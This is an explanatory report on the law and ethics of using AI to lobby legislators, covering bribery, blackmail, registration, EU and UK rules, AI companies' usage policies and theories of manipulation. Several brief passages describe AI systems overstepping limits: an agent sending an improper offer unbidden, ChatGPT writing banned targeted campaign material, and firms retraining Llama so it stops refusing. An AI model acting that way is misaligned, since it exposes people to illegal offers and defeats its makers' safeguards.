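American, European and British law leaves people largely free to persuade officials, with or without a language model. A lobbyist can study a legislator's votes and district and send her a letter written for her alone, but he cannot pay for her vote or threaten her to get it, and he may have to register. Most of these rules depend on who offers what to whom, so it seldom matters whether a person or a program wrote the message.

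### What the law protects

The US First Amendment protects free speech and the right to petition the government, which includes asking a legislator to vote a certain way. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to a campaign by railroads for laws that would hurt their competitors in trucking, even though the railroads' publicity firm had made its material look like the work of independent groups. Other laws can still apply to this kind of deception, known as astroturfing. California's SB 1159, for example, applies when a campaign uses AI to impersonate someone.

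The right to petition has limits. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that officials have no constitutional duty to listen, so they may ignore letters they distrust. In 1985 it held that people who petition the government can still be liable for libel. A lobbyist could therefore be sued for sending a legislator an accusation that an AI model invented about a rival.

Other false claims to a member carry less legal risk. The main federal law against false statements, 18 USC 1001, covers statements to Congress only in administrative matters, such as legally required filings, and in official investigations. It usually doesn't cover a false statistic in an ordinary lobbying memo, so the main penalty is losing the member's trust.

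In the European Union, the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, and residents may petition the European Parliament. Governments may limit political expression if the limit is necessary and proportionate and serves a legitimate public interest.

### What counts as a bribe

Under 18 USC 201, it is a crime to corruptly offer a federal official anything of value to influence an official act, even if the official refuses. It is also a crime to reward a federal official for an official act, even without a prior agreement. Lawyers call such a reward a gratuity. An official who accepts a bribe can go to prison for up to 15 years, compared with two for an illegal gratuity, according to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snyder v. United States* (2024).

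*Snyder* concerned a mayor in Indiana who received $13,000 from a truck company after his city had bought its trucks. Prosecutors used a different law, 18 USC 666, which covers state and local officials. Six justices held that this law forbids bribes but not gratuities. *Supreme Court limits scope of anti-bribery law* (Howe) reports that state and local governments already regulate gifts to their officials, and that the majority did not think Congress had meant to add a federal prison sentence of up to ten years. Faegre Drinker (2024) points out that a gratuity may still break other laws. Promising an official before a vote to pay them afterward is still bribery, because the agreement came first.

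The Court had already narrowed the meaning of "official act" in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). Virginia's governor and his wife had accepted about $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his dietary supplement. The Court held that setting up a meeting, hosting an event or talking to another official is not by itself an official act. An official act requires the official to decide or act on a specific matter, or to press or advise another official to do so.

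*McDonnell* is little help to anyone trying to buy a vote, because a vote on a bill is clearly an official act. It matters more for people seeking access to officials. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, describing people as donors got them meetings with more senior officials. That may be unfair to other constituents, but a meeting alone would not count as an official act under the Court's test.

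### Concessions and donations

When a whip offers to amend a bill in return for a vote, both sides trade official acts. In 2015 a federal appeals court considered a similar trade in the case of Rod Blagojevich, a former governor of Illinois. It held that exchanging one public act for another is ordinary political bargaining and "fundamentally unlike" selling a public act for private gain. The court threw out five of his convictions and upheld the rest. The deals that won over holdouts on the farm bill rule were also exchanges of official acts.

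A whip's offer can still be improper if it benefits the member personally. In 2003 Tom DeLay, the House majority leader, offered to endorse Representative Nick Smith's son, who was running for Congress, if Smith voted for a Medicare bill. The House ethics committee admonished DeLay the following year. A planning program told only to find what would win each vote might well suggest such an offer, because that instruction doesn't distinguish benefits to a member's family from benefits to her district.

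A whip may promise to support public money for a bridge in a member's district. A company that offers to pay for the bridge if she votes yes runs a much greater legal risk, because the bribery law also covers things of value that go to someone other than the official. The company may tell her that a bill would make a new factory profitable and that it would then hire 200 people, because that is an argument about the bill's effects. But an offer to build the factory in her district if she votes yes sounds like a payment, even if the number of jobs is the same.

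Donors may give campaign money to legislators who agree with them, and may hope that it helps. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the extortion case of a state legislator, the Supreme Court held that a campaign contribution is criminal only if the official makes an explicit promise in return. Lower courts have disagreed about how openly the two sides must state the bargain. Large donations can meet the test. In 2023 a jury convicted Larry Householder, a former speaker of the Ohio House, over a scheme in which an energy company and its affiliates gave about $60 million to a group he secretly controlled, and he helped pass a bailout of the company's nuclear plants.

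AI makes it easier to link a donation to a request for a vote by mistake. Lobbying software can store a legislator's votes and her donors in the same profile, so a model asked for a persuasive email might mention last month's donation just before asking for her vote. That sentence alone would not prove bribery, but a prosecutor would consider it relevant.

Bribery also requires a person to have corrupt intent. A lobbyist who approves an illegal offer drafted by a model is responsible for it. If an AI agent emailed the offer without his knowledge, the company would still have to explain the offer, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that he intended it unless he had told the agent to do whatever it took.

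### Threats

A lobbyist may tell a member that his group will publicise her vote and support her opponent, which is ordinary politics. The Constitution does not protect a threat of violence if the sender was at least reckless about whether the recipient would take it as a threat. Threatening to assault or kill a member of Congress to interfere with her work is a federal crime.

Threatening to reveal a private matter, such as an affair, unless a member votes a certain way is harder to classify. The best-known federal extortion law, the Hobbs Act, covers obtaining property through fear. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), an investment manager threatened to expose a state lawyer's alleged affair unless the lawyer recommended his fund. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the manager's conviction because a recommendation is not property that one person can obtain from another. The same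 reasoning would probably apply to a vote.

That does not make the threat legal. The District of Columbia's blackmail law covers threats to expose a secret, true or not, in order to make someone do or not do "any act". Many states have similar laws against coercion. Threatening a member with weaknesses found in public records is illegal even if the search itself was legal.

### Who has to register as a lobbyist

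The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes some paid lobbyists register with Congress. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client if he meets both of these tests:

- He makes more than one lobbying contact, meaning an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered federal official on the client's behalf about matters such as legislation.
- He spends at least 20% of his working time for that client on lobbying over three months, including research and preparation for contacts.

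A lobbying firm doesn't have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying, and an organisation with its own lobbyists is exempt if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying. These thresholds have applied since 2025. Whips don't have to register, because the Act exempts public officials acting in their official capacity.

AI could take some people below the 20% threshold without reducing their contact with officials. Suppose a company's policy director works 480 hours a quarter. She spends 60 hours contacting officials and 50 preparing, which is 23% of her time, so she counts as a lobbyist. If a model cuts her preparation to 20 hours and she fills the time with other work, her share falls to 17%. She could then send the same letters to the same members without counting as a lobbyist. If she was the company's only lobbyist, it would no longer have to register.

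The Act defines a contact as a communication on a client's behalf and does not specify who must write it, so an email that a model drafts and a lobbyist sends is a contact. The Act is harder to apply to an agent that chooses recipients and sends messages by itself, because a "lobbyist" has to be an individual and a firm registers only if it employs one. The sensible reading is that whoever sets the agent to work makes the contacts, but no court seems to have ruled on this. Declaring that software is not a person, as California has done for public comments, would not help, because it could leave a contact that no lobbyist made.

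### Why campaigns aimed at the public are exempt

The Act covers communication with officials, so a group that spends millions urging constituents to write to Congress does not have to register for that alone. This limit goes back to *United States v. Harriss* (1954), in which the Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying law after reading it to cover mainly direct contact with members. In 2007 the Senate voted 55 to 43 to remove a proposed requirement to disclose paid grassroots campaigns. Opponents feared it would burden ordinary political speech. Some states, including Washington, require sponsors of such campaigns to register.

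The exemption made more sense when a campaign had to persuade each constituent to write. If a company's software writes the letters and constituents only approve them, the constituents are still the senders. If the constituents never approved the letters, they are arguably the company's own lobbying contacts under false names, though that argument also seems to be untested.

Even registered lobbyists disclose little about their methods. Their quarterly reports list issues, fees and the chambers or agencies they contacted, but not which members they approached or what they said.

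### Lobbying for foreign interests

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 applies to people who try to influence US officials or the American public on behalf of a foreign government, party, company or individual. A public relations firm that runs an AI letter-writing campaign for a foreign ministry would therefore have to register, even if it never contacted Congress. It would also have to label material it distributes for the ministry. Agents of foreign companies can often register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, if a foreign government is not the main beneficiary.

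Deliberate violations carry up to five years in prison. But in February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, so most firms that fail to register now face a much smaller risk of prosecution.

### Does a private letter count as political advertising in the EU?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) covers messages "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum or "a legislative or regulatory process". Most of its rules took effect on 10 October 2025 (European Commission, *New EU rules on political advertising come into effect*, 2025). Publishers must label political ads and disclose who paid for them.

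The regulation clearly covers outside lobbying. The European Commission's *Draft guidance on political advertising*, which preceded the final version of October 2025, gives the examples of a campaign launched in response to a specific amendment and a trade association posting a statement on its own social media account to influence a bill. The legislative process must already exist or be clearly under way.

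How the law applies is less obvious when that association's employee uses a model to write privately to one MEP. Read literally, the definition of political advertising includes this letter, because the letter aims to influence a legislative process and the definition covers messages that an organisation prepares in-house and delivers "by any means".

Most of the regulation's duties would still not apply. The duty to label ads falls on publishers, which make them available to the public. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the regulation's articles, also exempts electronic messages and phone calls from the transparency rules if no political advertising service is involved. It is less clear whether a letter from a paid consultancy would be exempt, because the consultancy might count as such a service.

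The targeting rules also apply to in-house messages, and that recital does not exempt anyone from them. A sender who uses personal data to aim an online political ad at a specific person must have collected the data from that person and obtained their explicit consent. The sender may not profile people by their political opinions at all. If a private email counted as an ad, an association would, oddly, need an MEP's consent before sending her an argument based on her votes. A whip would need it too, because any message from an elected politician counts as political advertising unless it is purely private or commercial. The exemption for parties writing to their members does not cover tailored messages.

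The drafters probably did not intend this. The recitals justify the targeting rules mainly by the dangers of manipulating voters and fragmenting public debate, and they affirm people's right to share political ideas. The better reading is that a private letter to a legislator is not political advertising, though the regulation does not expressly exclude it. A paid online ad aimed only at people who work in the European Parliament would be covered. The advertiser would have to disclose any use of AI to target or deliver the ad, but this rule does not cover using AI to write it.

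### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence "the voting behaviour of natural persons in the exercise of their vote ...". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) treat the link to an election or referendum as a requirement, and *Recital 62* explains that the rule is meant to protect citizens' right to vote. A tool designed to change an MEP's vote on a bill therefore falls outside this category. The same is probably true when MEPs elect the president of the Commission, although that vote is called an election.

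Tools used only in the back office would be exempt anyway, because the category covers only systems whose output people are directly exposed to. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* also excludes software that monitors politicians' bills and amendments. It includes a chatbot that talks to voters to win support for a candidate "or policy". That could cover some outside lobbying, but the guidelines also require a link to an election or referendum, so a chatbot promoting an ordinary bill is a doubtful case.

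The draft guidelines are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. A July 2026 amendment delayed the duties themselves until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* repeats an earlier criticism that the Act does not seem protective enough.

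Other parts of the Act do apply to legislators. The Act bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm, though an ordinary lobbying email would rarely meet that test. Companies must also design AI systems so that people interacting with them know they are AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that answered an MEP's emails by itself would need to make clear that it was AI.

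The AI Act requires companies that provide AI models to mark generated text in a form that software can detect. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market. The lobbyist does not have this duty, and the mark may not survive if he rewrites the text. The Act also requires users to disclose some AI-written text that they publish to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A private letter is not published, so the lobbyist does not have to tell the MEP that a model wrote it.

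### Files on politicians

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to politicians too. It restricts the use of information about political opinions, except information that people have clearly made public themselves. A lobbyist can usually rely on this exception for an MEP's speeches and recorded votes, but it would not cover a model's guess about her health or religion, or a note that she privately disagrees with her party. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that information that indirectly reveals something sensitive has the same protection as information that reveals it directly.

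Lobbyists also have to tell people when they keep files on them. In 2021 France's data-protection authority fined Monsanto, the original maker of Roundup, €400,000 for failing to do this. A public relations firm had compiled a list of more than 200 politicians, journalists and others for the company. The firm scored each person from 1 to 5 on influence, credibility and support for Monsanto on subjects such as pesticides. The authority said that lobbyists may create and keep such files without consent, but that the people listed must be able to object.

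Lobbying software can now produce a more elaborate version of Monsanto's list for a whole parliament in an afternoon. Nothing in the decision suggests that automating such a list would remove the duty to inform the people on it. The United States has no comparable federal law, and lobbyists there can generally profile legislators from public records without telling them.

### Britain

Much of the lobbying this report describes would fall outside British registration rules. The Transparency of Lobbying Act 2014 covers consultants who are paid to communicate with ministers or the most senior civil servants on a client's behalf. It does not cover lobbyists who work directly for a company, or approaches to ordinary MPs. Scotland's own law covers lobbying of members of its parliament, but only in face-to-face conversations, including video calls, so a lobbyist who sent them AI-written emails instead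 would not have to register those emails.

Foreign governments face stricter rules. Since July 2025, anyone directed by a foreign power to carry out political influence activities in the UK has had to register the arrangement. The requirement can cover approaches to MPs and campaigns aimed at the public, whatever software the sender uses.

### Proposals for disclosure

None of these laws requires a lobbyist to tell a legislator that AI wrote or tailored a private appeal, and there seems to have been no prominent proposal in 2025 or 2026 to require it. The EU's register of those who lobby on EU policy has no such rule either. The European Parliament has backed a directive on lobbying on behalf of non-EU countries, but it concerns who pays for the lobbying, not whether AI is used. BILL's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation*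 lists the directive as still under negotiation with national governments.

A rule requiring lobbyists to disclose only whether they had used AI would soon be of little use, since nearly all of them would say yes. Legislators would learn more from knowing who paid for a campaign, how many messages its software sent and whether each named sender approved the text. A rule requiring those disclosures would also cover campaigns that used templates or cheap labour instead of a model.

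### Which acts are legal?

| Act | Legal status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model to write to a member about her public record | Legal in the US, EU and UK | Political expression, though European data-protection law applies |
| A whip offering an amendment or public project for a vote | Legal in the US | Trades one public act for another |
| A whip offering to help a member's relative for a vote | Against US House ethics standards, and possibly a crime | Benefits the member personally |
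| A company offering to pay for a local project if a member votes yes | Probably bribery in the US | Gives something of value for an official act |
| Donating to a member who already agrees | Legal in the US within donation limits | No promise in return |
| Donating in return for a promised vote | Bribery | An explicit exchange |
| Paying an official after a vote, with no earlier agreement | A crime for US federal officials; depends mainly on state law for state officials | Federal law treats the two groups differently |
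| Threatening to publicise a member's vote | Legal | Ordinary political speech |
| Threatening to reveal an affair unless a member votes yes | A crime in Washington, DC and many states | Blackmail or coercion, though probably not Hobbs Act extortion |
| Contacting members of Congress repeatedly for a client | Legal, but may require registration | Time and money thresholds |
| Organising real constituents to write to Congress | Legal, usually without federal registration | The lobbying law covers direct contact; foreign interests face stricter rules |
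| Paying for an online ad about a pending EU law | Legal with a label | Targeting with personal data needs explicit consent |
| Keeping scored files on European politicians without telling them | Usually a breach of the GDPR | People have a right to know and to object |

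## What do AI companies' rules say about lobbying?

Legal lobbying can still break the rules of the company whose model the lobbyist uses. As of late 2026, OpenAI bans lobbying by name but does not define it. Anthropic banned lobbying until September 2025 and now bans only deceptive kinds. Google's general policy and Meta's rules for its Llama models do not mention lobbying, though both ban impersonation and other deception. Most public evidence of enforcement concerns election campaigns and foreign influence operations, not lobbyists.

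AI companies publish usage policies that set out what customers may do with their models, and these policies bind customers by contract. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, make users promise that what they type and what they direct Claude to do will not violate its policy. The usual penalty for a breach is losing access. A legislator who receives a misleading letter is not a party to the contract, so she can complain to the company but would struggle to enforce its rules herself.

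### OpenAI bans lobbying without defining it

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. It bars customers from using OpenAI's services to "manipulate or deceive people", "including any use for" a list of activities that contains "political campaigning, lobbying". Taken literally, that bans all lobbying, even a charity's honest letter to a senator. The words "any use" favour this reading, though a lobbyist could argue that OpenAI means only manipulative lobbying, because the list gives examples of manipulation and similar harms.

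OpenAI presents its help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* as a guide to its limits on both campaigning and lobbying, but the article defines only campaigning. The definition covers producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, a list that does not include bills in Congress.

The article does show what OpenAI allows and forbids campaigns to do. Campaigns and "advocates" may use its models to summarise public records, prepare internal briefings and draft talking points for a person to deliver. They may not automate outreach, have a model decide who should receive which message, or produce individualised messages for distribution, "even if a human reviews them". The rules also ban fake voter letters and fake comments. If OpenAI treats lobbying in the same way, a lobbyist may ask ChatGPT to prepare her for a meeting with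 a senator, but not to write a different email to each of 50 senators. It is less clear whether she may ask for one email to one senator, which would be individualised but hardly "scaled".

OpenAI's policy also leaves unclear whether the ban covers whips and government officials, because it doesn't exempt them as American lobbying law does. The British government's Parlex tool uses GPT-4o to help civil servants anticipate MPs' objections to a bill. That work comes close to lobbying, if lobbying means any attempt to influence legislators. OpenAI probably doesn't intend to ban such work, and it can grant exceptions to particular partners.

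OpenAI's privacy rules also affect lobbyists. Customers may not profile people's "private or sensitive information" without authorisation, or classify individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits. These rules seem to allow a lobbyist to summarise a legislator's recorded votes but not to guess her religion, and it is doubtful that they allow scoring her loyalty to the party leader.

OpenAI's ban was more specific in March 2023, when it covered four activities: producing campaign material in high volumes, aiming it at particular demographic groups, building chatbots that campaign or lobby, and building other products for either purpose. A consultant who used ChatGPT to improve one letter to a legislator probably broke none of these rules. In January 2024 OpenAI said that it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and that it would not let people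 build applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more.

A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October 2025 already has today's wording on lobbying. This version of the ban is shorter and less detailed than the earlier one and, as written, broader. OpenAI's latest revision changed its rules on training other models, protecting children and high-stakes uses, but did not change the wording on lobbying.

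### Anthropic dropped its ban

Anthropic went the other way. It first widened its ban on lobbying and then removed it.

| In force from | Rule on lobbying with Claude |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Businesses may not use it for "political advocacy or lobbying" |
| 6 June 2024 | Nobody may use it to influence decisions by officials, legislators or regulators |
| 15 September 2025 | Lobbying is allowed, but not with false or fabricated information |
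| 12 November 2026 | The policy no longer mentions lobbying, but bans hidden sponsors and several other kinds of deception |

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) listed lobbying among uses forbidden to businesses, so it did not clearly stop a private citizen from asking for help with a letter. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) applied to everyone, and its definition of lobbying included "direct communication with officials" on policy matters and campaigns to sway the public on specific legislation. Under that policy, a resident who asked Claude to help her write to her legislator about a bill was breaking the rules. Anthropic announced the change in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), describing it as a clearer definition of something it had always prohibited. The company restated the ban in *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), a month before that year's US elections.

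Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains why the company dropped the ban. Users had complained that the "blanket approach" got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic decided to forbid only deceptive or disruptive uses and those involving "voter and campaign targeting". The 2025 version therefore still banned personalised campaign targeting based on data about individuals.

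The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not include that ban on targeting. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, lists this version's effective date as 12 November 2026. Lobbyists may now use Claude to fit an argument to one legislator's record and district if they follow the policy's other rules.

Two of those rules mention officials. Customers may not "intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of messages meant to influence officials or the public. They also may not send officials automated messages "at scale that conceal their artificial origin". The second rule is stricter on lobbyists' private appeals than American or European law is.

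The sponsorship rule clearly covers a company that uses Claude to lobby through an invented citizens' group. It is less clear how the rule applies to a trade association that writes letters for real constituents, who approve and send them without mentioning the association. The association has not lied about its role, but legislators may not learn of it, and Anthropic does not explain whether failing to disclose that role counts as concealment.

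The drug company's letter in Nay's experiment left out the company's commercial motive, but the company would still have signed it. The sponsorship rule would not apply, because the signature would show who the sponsor was. The separate ban on misleading information about policies would apply if the letter's reasons were false.

Other parts of the policy prohibit astroturfing, impersonation, extortion and manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions. Anthropic also forbids customers to build or sell tools for astroturfing, so a letter-writing company could break the rules before any client sent a forged letter. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, Anthropic's guidance on AI agents, also bans spamming government services and automating influence operations.

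Anthropic's surveillance rule could prohibit some routine work in lobbying and party management. It forbids customers from tracking a person without consent by monitoring their "online activities, communications, or associations". The exceptions include journalism and anonymised analysis, but not lobbying or party management. Read literally, the rule would stop a lobbyist from using Claude to follow a senator's public posts. It would also cover Caucus Pulse's monitoring of House members' posts if Claude did that work. Anthropic was probably thinking of stalkers and police forces, but it has not exempted monitoring of elected officials' public statements.

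By contrast, its rule on compiling profiles for sale or disclosure to others applies only when the profile helps someone do something else that the policy forbids. A company that sells briefings on legislators, based on public records, would not break this rule if its clients used them for honest lobbying.

### Google and Meta

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024 and was still current in August 2026. Most of its rules on misleading people apply only when the customer acts "in order to deceive". Under those rules, customers may not impersonate someone without saying so, make misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes", or claim that a person alone created a model's output. A lobbyist who sends a senator an accurate memo written by Gemini does not break these rules unless he claims to have written it alone.

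Meta has different rules for different models. Its *Use Policy* for Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download, forbids disinformation, spam, impersonation and presenting the model's output as human-written. Companies that use Meta's newer models through its online service must follow a separate policy, under terms that Meta last updated on 5 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Meta's election rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads protect voters from interference and false information about how to vote, as Meta (2026) explained before the US midterms, but they do little to protect legislators from forged letters.

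| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 20 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 17 December 2024 | 2024 |
| Lobbying | Banned, undefined | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Officials | Not named, but lobbying implies them | Named in two rules | Not named | Not named |
| Targeting | Banned for election campaigns | No general ban | No specific rule | No specific rule |
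| Impersonation | Banned | Banned if misleading | Banned if meant to deceive | Banned without consent or legal right |
| Profiling | No profiling of private information without authorisation | No tracking without consent | No tracking without consent | Must respect privacy law |
| Undisclosed influence | No fake letters or comments | No hidden sponsors, astroturfing or disguised mass messages | No false claims that only a human wrote it | No passing off output as human |

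### How companies want the models to behave

A usage policy binds the customer. Companies also publish documents that describe how a model should respond, and use them to guide its training. These documents can conflict with the usage policy.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* let a model write persuasive political content, even for a broad audience, but forbid it to exploit the particular characteristics of a person or group to manipulate their political views. They also direct the model not to pursue its own agenda and to take an objective point of view by default. Under these rules ChatGPT could write a strong speech supporting a farm bill amendment, but the customer who asked for it might still break OpenAI's usage policy by using it to lobby.

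Anthropic's equivalent, which it calls a constitution, relies more on judgement. The January 2026 version tells Claude not to manipulate people, and treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Claude should be even-handed on contested political questions, but it may argue one side when a user asks, and this does not count as lying. Whether Claude should help a user deceive someone else is a separate question that depends on the harm it could do.

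In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to help anyone gain power illegitimately. Claude should consider whether people are using a fair process or relying on fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic accepts that people seek power and advantage in ordinary political life. A whip who offers an amendment in exchange for a vote easily passes this test, but threatening to expose a legislator's affair is coercion and fails. The openness criterion is harder to apply to private lobbying, because whips and lobbyists have legitimate reasons to keep many conversations confidential.

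Google tells users that Gemini should not "pass judgment on your point of view", which suggests that it should help lobbyists on either side of a bill. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026, but had not yet used it in training. The draft requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A model told to find 218 votes would therefore have to report failure if it could get them only through an improper offer.

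### What is known about enforcement

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor how customers use their models and can cut off those who break the rules. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated checks and human review, notices to users, and possible restrictions after repeated violations. Meta keeps what customers send to its online models for as long as it needs to detect misuse. None of these policies gives the number of accounts restricted for lobbying.

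The best-known enforcement cases do not involve ordinary lobbying. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a developer's account over Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. In June 2025 it reported banning accounts, probably based in China, whose users posed as journalists and analysts. They had used ChatGPT to work on a letter to a US senator about a nominee for a government post, though OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent it. A company can sometimes catch such covert attempts to influence a legislator, but its investigators pay far more attention to foreign operations than they would to a domestic trade association.

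Models have also written political material that their makers' rules forbade. In August 2023 the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump, and ChatGPT wrote one, although OpenAI had banned campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. More recently, models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed instructions to change people's political opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments. Both cases involved persuading the public, so they do not show how often a current model would refuse a lobbyist.

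In September 2026 the Washington Post found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions, despite the company's limits on campaign use. The payments alone do not prove that any of them broke the rules, because OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists translation, planning, internal briefings and "everyday writing" among the things a campaign may do. A spending record doesn't show whether a candidate's staff used the subscription to check a budget or to write 10,000 different emails to voters. Proving a breach would require the prompts, or the messages along with evidence of how the campaign produced them.

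OpenAI could look at those prompts, but even a company that can read every request often can't tell whether a customer is hiding who is behind a campaign. If a customer asks for 500 different letters from residents who oppose a new fee, the request would look the same whether the residents had agreed to send them or knew nothing about them. If the customer is a software company that writes letters for its own clients, the AI company may not know who the client is either. Rules against hidden sponsorship are therefore among the hardest to enforce, unless a journalist, a recipient or a former employee supplies the missing information.

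A company that makes a downloadable model usually can't see the requests people send it. A lobbying firm can run Llama on its own computers without an account that Meta could suspend. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives an email address for reporting violations, so Meta depends on somebody noticing the misuse and working out which model produced it. The firm can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests, or make it more persuasive by adding a second model to choose its replies, as researchers did in the British experiments.

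## Where should an assistant stop helping?

An AI assistant should help people make honest, signed appeals to officials. It should refuse to invent senders, mislead legislators or look for private weaknesses to use against them. Requests are harder to judge when every statement is honest but the whole may still mislead, such as a request for a different letter to each member of a legislature. The law and AI companies' rules settle some of these cases, and the rest are left to judgement.

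### The case for broad help

Asking a legislator to vote a certain way is lawful political participation. If an assistant will help someone write to a newspaper about a bill, it needs a special reason not to help them write to a legislator who will vote on it.

Officials are also harder to fool than most people. A legislator expects lobbyists to be one-sided, deals with the same ones for years, and has aides who can check a claim. Tailoring a memo with AI also probably adds little to its effect. But officials are less protected when their aides are overstretched. The Brennan Center points out that congressional staff face growing volumes of mail and enormous bills, with limited access to the tools lobbyists use.

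Small groups may gain the most from an assistant's help. A large company that an assistant turns away can hire a lobbyist, but a tenants' group with one part-time organiser usually can't. Nay, in *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*, suggests that cheaper lobbying could help non-profits and individual citizens more than well-funded organisations, though campaign donations arguably matter more than anything a model can write. The Congressional Data Coalition's *MyCapitol.ai, a digital advocacy platform* describes a tool that uses Claude to summarise bills and draft letters, policy briefs and sample bill text for small organisations that lack the time.

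### The case for tighter limits

A lobbyist who persuades a pivotal member of a legislature changes the law for everyone, which in the United States means about 340 million people. A false claim that sways one member can therefore do far more damage than the same claim made to a voter, whose ballot is one among many thousands.

Officials also owe their judgement to other people. A voter may choose a candidate because she likes his voice, without having to explain herself, but a legislator votes on behalf of her constituents. Newhouse, in *Institutional Corruption*, analyses failures to meet this obligation as breaches of fiduciary duty, the duty that a trustee has towards the people whose money he manages. Tricking a legislator mainly harms the public, just as tricking a trustee into a bad investment mainly harms the people he serves.

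The people whom a bill would affect are usually absent when a lobbyist asks an assistant for help. If a landlords' association wants a memo against a bill on lead pipes, the assistant gets facts from the landlords and nothing from the tenants who drink the water. In court, a lawyer would reply for the tenants, but a memo about an obscure clause may get no reply. The political theorist Mark Warren holds that everyone affected by a collective decision should have a chance to influence it in proportion to their stake, and a private appeal to one legislator gives the tenants no such chance.

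These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the case for broad help is mostly about who may approach an official, while the case for tighter limits is mostly about what methods they may use. An assistant could therefore help almost anyone and still be strict about methods.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving them reasons. Philosophers disagree about how to define it precisely, and their definitions lead to different limits on what an assistant should help with.

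*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's decision-making. It contrasts this with coercion, which leaves someone no acceptable alternative, and with persuasion, which appeals openly to their ability to weigh their options. Persuasion in this sense includes open incentives. A car dealer who wants her staff to work late can argue that summer evenings bring in more customers or offer overtime pay, and both are persuasion. By the same reasoning, a whip who openly offers a member an amendment in exchange for her vote is not manipulating her.

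On their account, people can also manipulate others with true information. In one of their examples, friends who want someone to drink less post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She decides not to drink, without knowing that they planned it. A lobbyist could do something similar by quietly placing accurate stories in a member's local paper, so that the member believes her district has become worried on its own.

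Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that manipulation should not be defined as hidden influence, because many hidden influences are harmless and some manipulation is obvious. For example, home buyers may know exactly why an estate agent has filled a house with the smell of fresh cookies and still be swayed by it. Klenk adds that defining manipulation as hidden shifts part of the burden onto its targets, who must learn to spot it.

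Under Klenk's test of indifference, someone manipulates people when he wants to influence them and chooses his method for some purpose other than showing them reasons. This definition suits AI because it covers harm that nobody intended. In the British persuasion experiments, a second model chose whichever reply it predicted would change a person's opinion most. If a lobbying product chose emails to legislators in that way, they would be manipulative by Klenk's test even if every one were accurate.

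That standard seems too strict. A lobbyist may send a legislator a report on crops in her district only because he expects it to persuade her, but the report still gives her a good reason. His indifference to the quality of her reasons is a warning sign, since he would presumably have sent something worse if he had expected it to persuade her more effectively.

### When the official is not the victim

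A legislator can fully understand and welcome an appeal and still fail the public. *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (Thompson, 2018) describes how this can happen without a bribe. Its main example is the Keating Five, US senators who improperly intervened with regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan businessman who had contributed to their campaigns. At least some of them did not seem to have corrupt motives. They could believe they were doing their jobs, because legislators are supposed to raise campaign money and help constituents.

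Thompson calls this institutional corruption and identifies three features. The official gains something useful for her political work, such as campaign money, rather than a personal luxury. The donor gets access more than a particular decision. The arrangement tends to undermine the institution's proper procedures, whatever anyone intended. The experiment in which donors got meetings with more senior congressional officials shows the kind of advantage he means.

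Thompson reports two objections to the theory. Ferretti argues that someone is always to blame for institutional corruption, and Kurer asks who decides which procedures are proper. Thompson replies to objections like Kurer's that people agree on enough basic principles, such as a fair opportunity for citizens to take part in decisions and hold their representatives to account.

The theory is hard for an assistant to apply because it concerns patterns, and a single donor's request for a meeting looks ordinary. But it does support a simple precaution, which is that an assistant can avoid mentioning donations in any message that asks for a meeting or a vote, and tell the client why.

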